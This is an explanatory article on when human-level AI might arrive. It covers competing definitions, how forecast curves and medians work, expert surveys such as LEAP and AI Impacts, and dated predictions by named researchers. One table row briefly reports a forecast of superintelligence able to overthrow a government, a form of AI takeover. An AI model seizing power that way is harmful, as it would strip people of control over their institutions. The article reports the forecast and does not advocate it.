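# When will human-level AI arrive? The spread of expert forecasts and the objections of Deutsch, Brooks and Hofstadter

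## What a forecast of human-level AI says

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across the full range of human abilities. No system does this as of December 2026. Researchers have tried to predict when it will arrive since the field began in the 1950s. Forecasters call such a prediction a timeline, and researchers' current timelines range from the next few years to the next century and beyond.

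Three skeptics of early dates have argued their case in unusual detail. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, holds that nobody can program a general intelligence without first understanding how people create new explanations. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, argues that success in the laboratory is a long way from a machine that works reliably at scale. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, doubted for decades that machines would soon rival human thought, but said in 2023 that he had changed his mind. Such arguments are conservative critiques, a nonpolitical term here for arguments that forecasts of early arrival are too confident.

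### What counts as human-level

AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies AI forecasting, describes human-level AI as AI that can reproduce roughly everything a human can do. The group notes that this leaves much open. The machine might cost as much to run as a worker's wage, or ten billion dollars a year. It might give a slightly worse haircut than a barber for far less money. Few people care whether it looks human, and a common definition requires only the skills that employers pay for. Definitions also differ on whether physical work counts, which matters a lot for the forecast date.

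Surveys of AI researchers use stricter terms. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether employers had adopted them. They also asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two events ought to fall close together, but respondents date them decades apart.

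"Every task" is a very high bar, and some forecasters prefer a lower, numerical one. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, suggested a machine that can do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list at least as well as the median person paid to do them. It may need up to six months of training and may cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker. At that price it would replace almost nobody, but it would show that human-level AI is possible. AI Impacts points out that some questions, such as how people will react to it, depend on a machine existing at any cost, while jobs and economic growth depend on one that costs about as much as a human.

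Human-level AI is best known as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term that people define differently. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, means a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% using the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, distinguishes two levels. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg's "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. His "full AGI", which he expects three to six years later, can also achieve exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories.

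The most exact definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Like the definitions from DeepMind, it leaves out physical tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to Hassabis's wording because a definition confined to cognitive tasks seems to exclude things like walking, and so is less general than its name implies.

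All this matters because machines don't improve evenly at everything. Something close to a system that proves hard theorems but cannot clear a dinner table already exists. The strongest AI systems today build on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks (programs that learn from examples rather than follow hand-written rules) trained on vast amounts of text. Chatbots run on LLMs, and so do agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. Alpöge found it by working with Claude, Anthropic's LLM, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer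 check each step, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The hypothesis was the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems that mathematicians had solved with AI since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

AI is doing less well at housework. The Californian company Figure sent a humanoid robot into 30 homes it had not been trained in, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the company reported that its system completed the whole task 56% of the time. A machine built for one chore can do much better. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* describes a French robot that folded towels in a laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate, at about two-thirds of a person's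 pace. The same article attributes the pattern to Moravec's paradox, that machines tend to be good at what people find hard and bad at what people find easy. The gap may narrow, since OpenAI's Astra, an LLM not designed for physical work, can teach itself to paint a picture when connected to a robotic arm, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*.

The theorem-prover is not human-level under the HLMI definition, because clearing a table is a task, or under the FAOL definition, because waiting tables is an occupation. Muehlhauser's 95% threshold could allow for a machine that cannot wait tables, but one that cannot handle objects also fails as a nurse, a cook and a plumber. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, or Hassabis's, the ability to clear a table is irrelevant. The system might still fall short, since proving theorems is one cognitive skill among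 many. Understanding AI notes that a model that can solve the hardest mathematical problems may still struggle to plan a wedding. Two people could therefore agree on everything that machines will be able to do in each coming year and still give dates decades apart, because one requires only that a machine can do office work and the other requires that it can wait tables too.

"Human-level" is also a slightly misleading name for any of these thresholds. Machines do not reach human standard at every skill at once, so a machine that reaches it at the last skill on the list will probably be far beyond people at most of the others. Both AI Impacts and Muehlhauser make this point. Much of what people hope or fear from human-level AI could therefore happen before any machine strictly qualifies.

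### A forecast is a curve over years

Once the definition is settled, a careful forecaster gives the probability that human-level AI will have arrived by various dates, such as 2030, 2045 and 2100, rather than naming a single year, which nobody knows. Plotted over time, these probabilities form a curve that never falls, since anything that has arrived by 2045 has also arrived by 2046. The curve need not reach 100%, and any shortfall in 2100 is the probability that human-level AI arrives later or never.

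A forecaster might give human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and an 80% chance by 2100. These figures imply a 40% chance that it arrives between 2030 and 2045, a 30% chance between 2045 and 2100, and a 20% chance that it arrives later or never. The forecaster's median is 2045, the date by which arrival is as likely as not.

A newspaper now misstates A's forecast by reporting that A "predicts human-level AI in 2045". The year 2045 is A's median, and A thinks arrival in that particular year is very unlikely, because 40% spread evenly over fifteen years is less than 3% a year. The headline also omits the one-in-ten chance that human-level AI arrives within about four years, which may matter most to someone drafting safety rules, and the one-in-five chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Comparing A with two other invented forecasters who have the same median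 makes these omissions clearer.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2045 | By 2100 | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| B | 1% | 50% | 99% | 1% |
| C | 35% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

All three forecasts appear in print as "2045". Yet B is nearly sure that human-level AI will arrive this century, but not soon. C thinks that today's methods may well produce it in a few years, but that it could take a very long time if they don't.

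Real forecasts lose information in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and when that would happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will happen. If it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance is therefore about 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065 (three-quarters of 80%), which puts even odds somewhere between those years, perhaps around 2057. These figures are rough, because the medians of a group don't strictly multiply. Someone who hears only "2050" will wrongly take it for even odds by that year. Forecaster A's curve shows the same effect in reverse, since leaving out the 20% for "after 2100 or never" moves A's median from 2045 to about 2041.

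People also confuse the median with the mode, which is the single most likely year. Arrival can't come earlier than today but can come arbitrarily late, so most of these curves have a long tail on the late side, and the mode falls before the median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* documents how the press mixed them up. The group's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was a scenario in which AI overtakes people during 2027. That year was a mode, while the median for AGI was 2028 for one author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and 2031 for another, Eli Lifland. The Guardian and others implied that the group had been confident of 2027, and when Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030, The Washington Post compared it with the old mode. That comparison made the forecast appear to have slipped by about three and a half years, when the median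 had slipped by about two and a half.

Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points, each a year paired with a probability, fitted a gamma distribution (a smooth curve with a long late tail) to them, and then averaged everyone's curves. Because a gamma curve eventually climbs toward 100%, a respondent who suspects that HLMI will never come can express this only as a very long tail. Averaging also hides whether respondents disagree with one another or are each unsure. If half of a group is certain of 2030 and the other half is certain of 2080, the average curve is the same as for a group in which every member thinks the two years equally likely. Only the first group has wide dispersion, meaning that its members' forecasts differ from one another.

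### Calibration and overconfidence

Forecasters are well calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should occur. Weather forecasters can check this within months. Human-level AI will arrive once, if at all, so nobody can check calibration on that question alone. If it arrived in 2029, that would not refute a forecaster who had given it a 10% chance of arriving by then, because such events sometimes happen. Evidence about calibration has to come from elsewhere, such as the forecaster's record on many smaller questions about AI, or how well experts have forecast other technologies.

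A forecast is overconfident if its range of dates is narrower, or its probability more extreme, than the evidence warrants. Predicting a late date can be just as overconfident as promising AGI in three years, even though it sounds more cautious. A forecaster who is 99% sure that no machine will reach human level before 2080 has to know that no short route exists, which takes at least as much insight into the unsolved problems as being 99% sure that one does.

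The symmetry isn't perfect over short spans, because most big things don't happen in any given year. Near-term confidence that human-level AI won't arrive is therefore easier to justify than confidence about the rest of the century. In his 2016 study, Muehlhauser was confident that HLMI would not arrive within ten years, and by his definition he was right. Beyond that, he thought only very wide ranges were appropriate. He gave a 70% chance that HLMI would arrive between 10 and 120 years out (2026 to 2136), and a 30% chance that it would not.

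He also suspected that forecasts tend to bunch together because people who have no idea when a technology will come may say 10 to 50 years. Anything sooner seems groundless without a clear path, and anything later seems overconfident unless they have a specific obstacle in mind. If he was right, some of the agreement among forecasters reflects what feels reasonable to say as much as what they know.

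A critic who shows that forecasts of early arrival rest on thin evidence gives a reason to put less probability on the next few years and more on late dates and on never. But there could still be a real chance of arrival by 2030. To justify moving nearly all of the probability into the next century, the critic must also explain what today's machines are missing and why it will take so long to find.

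## How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasts made in 2026 alone range from 2027 to after 2100. The most complete set comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025.

### What a panel of experts expects

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they recruited the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. The 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists from nongovernmental organizations. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters have an unusually accurate record in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. Most of LEAP's superforecasters finished in the top 2% in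 at least one year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In the first three waves of questions, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the experts wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their forecasts.

The eighth wave, which asked about AGI, ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI, as the institute defines it, exists. If that happens, the median expert put the date at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047.

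The experts' quartiles, 2039 and 2065, describe the uncertainty of a typical expert, not the gap between the panel's optimists and pessimists. Each panelist gives the year by which they see a 25%, a 50% and a 75% chance of AGI, and the institute reports the median answer to each. So even assuming that AGI will come this century, a typical expert needs a span of 26 years to cover the middle half of the possibilities. The experts' central dates could be closer together than that, or much further apart.

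Wave 8 was also the first to repeat an earlier question, one from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. The answers don't show whether forecasts of AGI's arrival date have changed. Panelists rated AI on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rate 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity 8 (of the century) and agriculture 9 (of the millennium). Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Among all participants, 15% raised their rating by more than one point, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the rest changed it by a point or less.

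Professional background explains little of the spread. In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, and these were rarely statistically significant. The superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts in those waves, but by wave 8 they gave earlier dates on two questions, one about AGI and one about the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate. Asked when an AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

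The panel is far more cautious than the people who run the leading AI companies. Murphy and colleagues describe those leaders as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In 2025 the average expert gave only a 23% chance that 2030 would look most like a "rapid progress" scenario, the closest of three to what some of the leaders had said, and 28% to a "slow" one in which AI stays close to its 2025 level. (The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argues that many panelists probably misread this question.)

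### Individual dates in late 2026

People who publicly give their own dates mostly choose earlier ones than the panel. Hassabis gave his view in an interview carried by Mint in October 2026, and CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* gives Legg's position as of September. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out a new view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave one of the earliest forecasts, which the blogger Zvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. At the other end, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects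 any date before 2030.

| Forecaster (2026) | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano (November) | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | One-in-three chance within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Kokotajlo (November) | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Legg (September) | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 50% by 2028 |
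| Hassabis (October) | AGI with the full cognitive range of the human brain | Within two to three years |
| Patel (November) | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Erdil (November) | The same milestone as Kokotajlo | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil (November) | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Marcus (mid-2026) | AGI, including physical skill and the highest creativity | Not this decade |
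| LEAP's median expert (April–May) | AGI in the institute's sense, with most of the panel agreeing | 2050, if before 2100 |

The intelligence explosion in the second row is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human level.

The last column contains different kinds of forecasts. Legg gives odds. Hassabis gives a range and Patel says "by 2030", but neither says how likely arrival is within that time. Measuring the gaps between these forecasts on a single axis would therefore be a mistake.

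Kokotajlo and Erdil are the exception, because they answered the same question. Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. (In the discussion itself, Erdil gave a closely related possibility 10 to 20% over the next three years.) Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but these are different events, so the thirteen-year gap doesn't directly measure their disagreement. Patel had planned a debate and reports that the two agreed much more than expected. Both thought either probability was high enough to call for a serious plan.

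Erdil was the skeptic in that conversation, but compared with the LEAP panel he looks more like an early forecaster. The typical expert's 25% chance of AGI by 2039 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and without that assumption the chance is about 20%. Erdil gives the same 20% chance to a harder milestone being reached before 2029, since the institute's AGI only has to beat a strong professional, not every expert alive. Both sides of a well-publicized debate can therefore be at the same end of expert opinion.

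Timing may explain part of the gap, because the panel answered in the spring, months before the run of solved mathematical problems that began in September. Selection probably explains some of it too, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to join or found an AI company, or to make a public career out of the subject. Some also choose their words to influence their audience. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. None of this shows that the early dates are wrong, but quotations from prominent people are not a representative sample of expert opinion.

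### AI company staff and the public

Forecasts inside an AI company can differ sharply from the public's. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded to a survey expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. Anthropic and the polling firm Morning Consult questioned 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. When Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults in September, the public's share had risen to 44%, an increase that chance alone is unlikely to produce in samples this large.

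These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. If everyone at a company thought a Nobel-level discovery slightly more likely than not, the survey result could be that 100% of them expect it. Such a discovery also wouldn't require human-level AI, since a system could make it and still be unable to run a small office.

The survey also asked people how much of their current work AI will be able to do by 2030. Anthropic staff expect 75%, and US workers expect 28%. But the groups do different work, so a roofer and an Anthropic engineer could hold identical views about AI in 2030 and still give very different answers. Much of the work at an AI company is programming and research on a computer, where current systems are strongest. The question about a Nobel-level discovery doesn't depend on the respondent's job, and the gap there is still 52 percentage points.

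### The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

The longest series of comparable forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in three surveys. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading venues, up from two in 2022. They received 2,778 replies, compared with 738 the year before. They found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and that adding venues had no notable effect on opinion. To keep the survey short, they gave each respondent a random selection of questions, so 1,714 people answered the one about HLMI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These respondents had to assume that science continues without major disruption.

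The headline result is the year in which the average of all the individual curves crosses 50%. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The thirteen-year shift happened in about fourteen months, between the second and third surveys, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that time. Measured from the year of each survey, the forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023. The year in which the average curve reached 10% moved much less, from 2029 in the 2022 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey.

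None of the years from these surveys represents a consensus. Grace and colleagues plotted random samples of individual curves around the average, and AI Impacts notes in its summary of the results that individuals disagreed a lot. The band around the average shows how precisely the survey measured that average. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people took part, not because researchers had begun to converge.

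Researchers seem only partly aware of how much their forecasts differ. In the survey, 671 of them rated how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and only 10% "a lot". Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents.

This survey's 2047 and LEAP's 2050 are forecasts of different milestones, so their closeness does not mean that the two groups of experts agree. HLMI is a much higher bar than the institute's AGI because it includes physical work and allows no exceptions among tasks. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected much faster progress than the 2026 panel did, even though AI had advanced a great deal in between. The wording of the questions could explain this as easily as a real difference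 in outlook, since the same 2023 respondents put full automation of labor, a nearly equivalent milestone, at 2116, almost seventy years after HLMI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gives another reason not to treat any single group's date as the expert view. Superforecasters and experts forecast when an "advanced AI", defined by the tournament's own list of criteria, would arrive. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters' answer was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. The superforecasters' date was therefore fourteen years later than the experts', whereas in LEAP's eighth wave it was three years earlier. This reversal may not mean much, because only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered in 2022 and the milestones differ,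 but it does show that superforecasters do not reliably give later dates than experts.

### Half disagreement, half doubt

An averaged curve doesn't show whether experts disagree with one another or are each unsure, but LEAP collects enough information from each expert to distinguish the two.

The separation rests on a standard result about variance, which measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. (Its square root is the standard deviation.) When researchers pool many people's forecasts into one distribution, the total variance equals the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means:

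total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance between their central dates

Two forecasters might have bell-shaped curves centered on 2035 and 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Each curve has a variance of 10², or 100, so the average variance within forecasters is 100. The central dates each lie 10 years from their mean of 2045, so the variance between forecasters is also 10², or 100. Disagreement therefore accounts for half of the total variance of 200. If the curves were centered on 2040 and 2050 instead, the variance between forecasters would be 5², or 25, and disagreement would account for a fifth of the total of 125.

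Murphy and colleagues did this for every question that let panelists express uncertainty in the first three waves. Each forecaster's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between forecasters for 51%, almost the same split as in the example.

The experts disagreed widely on particular questions. A quarter of them gave more than an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%. These problems are seven famous mathematical questions that a US institute selected in 2000. Patel notes that AI solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours around October 2026. On medicine, the top quarter expected most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, and the bottom quarter expected less than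 10%.

When disagreement and individual uncertainty contribute equally to the variance, better discussion can only narrow the forecasts so far. Suppose the two forecasters in the example discuss their views and both settle on 2045, but each remains as unsure as before. The pooled variance falls from 200 to 100, but the standard deviation falls only from about 14 years to 10. They now agree, but still can't say whether human-level AI will arrive in the 2030s or the 2050s. If each instead became certain of their original date, the pooled standard deviation would also be 10 years, because their dates would still be twenty years apart.

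The 49–51 split applies only loosely to arrival dates. It is an average over questions on topics such as electricity use, benchmark scores and working hours, and the panel's AGI question came later, in wave 8. A forecaster may also think that AGI will never come, and "never" cannot be averaged with years. If we set that possibility aside, a typical expert's forecast, whose middle half covers 26 years, has a standard deviation of roughly 19 years, assuming the curve is close to bell-shaped. If the even split also held for arrival dates, the experts' central dates would have a standard deviation of about 19 years too, and the pooled forecast would have one of about 27 years.

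### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Forecasters also change their own forecasts. Many prominent people have given two or more dates for something like AGI since 2023, and they have tended to revise them in the same direction at the same time, though definitions shifted enough to make small changes meaningless. Through 2023 and 2024, most of them moved to earlier dates. During 2025, most of those who revised moved to later dates, including Kokotajlo, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the community of the prediction site Metaculus. Between January and April 2026, everyone in this group who revised a forecast moved it earlier.

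Hassabis's revisions in 2026 are the best documented. In December 2025, according to Tom's Guide, he put AGI five to ten years away, or between about the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. He repeated that range at Davos in January. By late spring he had narrowed it to "2030 plus or minus a year", in a talk at Stanford that Marcus quotes. By October his forecast was two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029. In ten months the start of his range moved about two years earlier and the end about six.

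The definition of AGI may also have changed. Marcus quotes Hassabis at Davos in January as wanting AGI to show the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso, as well as the physical intelligence of athletes. The October interview describes AGI only by its cognitive range. If AGI no longer requires physical intelligence, this easier standard could account for some of the six-year difference. Marcus agrees with the January definition and date.

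Legg has kept the same date in his forecast, but what he predicts for that date has changed. At an event in March 2024, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder*, Legg stood by an earlier prediction of even odds by 2028 for an AGI that would match people's cognitive abilities and might exceed them. In December 2025 The Decoder reported the same odds and year, but only for "minimal AGI". In September 2026 Legg was still comfortable with that forecast. He had also said at the 2024 event that practical deployment was decades away, because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature, so the 2028 date does not indicate when machines will take over most work.

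Erdil's forecast was much later to begin with and has also moved earlier. A 2025 podcast interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which points to about 2055. By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel attributes the change of mind since then to three months of arguing about the question and watching AI progress in mathematics. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later during 2025, but by November 2026 Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate their own research in 2027.

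Several of the late-2026 revisions followed a single METR report. In early November, after three months inside Anthropic, METR reported that the company was progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects the reactions, including new forecasts from the AI Futures Project with earlier dates. He thinks forecasters were right to move their dates earlier, but that many were correcting an old mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months, and in his view a reader who believed them had little left to learn from METR. He also warns that some forecasters have overreacted and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default, when it is only a real possibility.

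Forecasters who move their dates later and then earlier are not necessarily forecasting badly. A forecaster who can foresee next year's revision should make it now, so sound revisions should be hard to predict, and a long run in one direction is more suspicious than a reversal. It is more concerning that so many forecasters reversed direction at the same time. They read the same reports and test the same models, and several of them argue with one another in public. If ten of them move their dates earlier in one month, they may all be responding to the same piece of news, and their revisions should not then be counted as ten independent pieces of evidence.

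## How definitions and question wording move the dates

The AI Impacts surveys can measure how much the question itself moves the dates, because Grace and colleagues gave different versions of it to randomly chosen groups of researchers.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In the 2023 survey, the average forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI (every task) by 2047 and of FAOL (every occupation) by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, but its forecast date was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues found the same contradiction in their earlier surveys, with gaps of 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

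Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) shows that the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) appears in the raw answers, before any averaging. Among respondents asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations, and the data allow a rough test of some.

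Respondents were asked to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the HLMI question, but this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. People answering about occupations may have allowed for a war or a collapse. On average, respondents gave HLMI an 18.3% chance within ten years and FAOL a 6.0% chance. If disruption were the only difference, and if it prevented automation altogether, they must have put the chance of a disruption by 2033 at about two-thirds (1 − 6.0/18.3). The same calculation for twenty years, using 34.7% and 12.3%, also gives about two-thirds, so nearly all of the risk would have to fall in the first decade. It is hard to believe that AI researchers expect this.

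Respondents may also picture manual work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. The wording gives them no reason to, since HLMI covers all tasks and not only intellectual ones, as Zvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey*, though they may have read it that way anyway. However, those asked about FAOL also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and the largest groups of answers were computing and mathematics (91), science (77), healthcare practitioners (56) and management (49). People thinking mainly of physical skill would surely have named plumbers and electricians.

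That naming exercise may be part of the cause. Before the FAOL question, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then of the occupation they thought would be automated last. So they already had a specific hard case in mind, and full automation can't come before the hardest occupation is automated. Respondents who answered about HLMI had no such prompt and may have imagined a typical task instead of the most difficult one. This seems the most plausible explanation, though nobody has tested it by changing the order of the questions.

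Some respondents may also have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. Someone who has just considered surgeons may imagine hospitals replacing them with machines. The survey has no data that could show whether this happened.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it, then assumed the same pace would continue. For example, an area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another twenty. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This supports the early date less than it seems to, because HLMI requires every area to reach human level, and the median area will get there well before the slowest.

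Readers mostly hear about the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

Grace and colleagues also varied how respondents gave their forecasts. Half received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of arrival to reach each one. The other half received fixed periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI) and estimated the probability of arrival within each. The two methods should give the same forecast, because anyone who thinks the chance will reach 50% in 2043 should also answer "50%" when asked about 2043.

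Grace and colleagues found that respondents asked to name years gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities gave it the same chance by 2057, 34 years away. The headline date of 2047 is between the two because it gives both halves of the sample equal weight.

Question wording also shifts the dates for much narrower milestones. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. But among those asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

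This 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined HLMI forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The move was still real, since even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37. But a reader who compares two surveys that used different methods could easily mistake the effect of the methods for a change in expert opinion.

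In all three surveys, respondents gave later dates when the question fixed the period and asked for a probability, and nobody knows which method is more accurate. Perhaps someone who has to name a number of years counts forward to something that feels like a long time, whereas someone who sees "10 years" can write 0%. Estimates of unfamiliar probabilities are easy to influence. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

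### How an average can hide two camps

To combine these answers, Grace and colleagues first fit a gamma curve to each respondent's three points. They choose the curve's two adjustable numbers, its shape and scale, to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the stated probabilities. Two numbers can match two points exactly but usually not three, so the curve sometimes misses the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, reducing the chance of no arrival by then from 10% to 0.02%.

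Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor, but replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points hardly changed the combined forecast.

The averaging matters more. For each year *t*, Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's fitted probabilities:

average chance by year *t* = [F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + Fₙ(*t*)] / *n*

Here F₁(*t*) is the first respondent's probability that the milestone arrives by year *t*, and *n* is the number of respondents. Averaging the years instead would not give a useful figure, because some people answered "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years, so the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years.

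Respondents are largely divided about FAOL rather than individually unsure, but the averaged curve doesn't show this. When Adamczewski plotted the individual probabilities for 2080 and for 2100, they formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The 2116 date is therefore a midpoint between people who expect full automation well before then and people who expect it much later or never. The HLMI answers also vary widely, but they don't form two clusters at any date.

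Adamczewski's preferred summary treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, pools the answers with equal weight, and takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The table compares this summary with the original method, which gives 2110 for FAOL in Adamczewski's rerun, not 2116.

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
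| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

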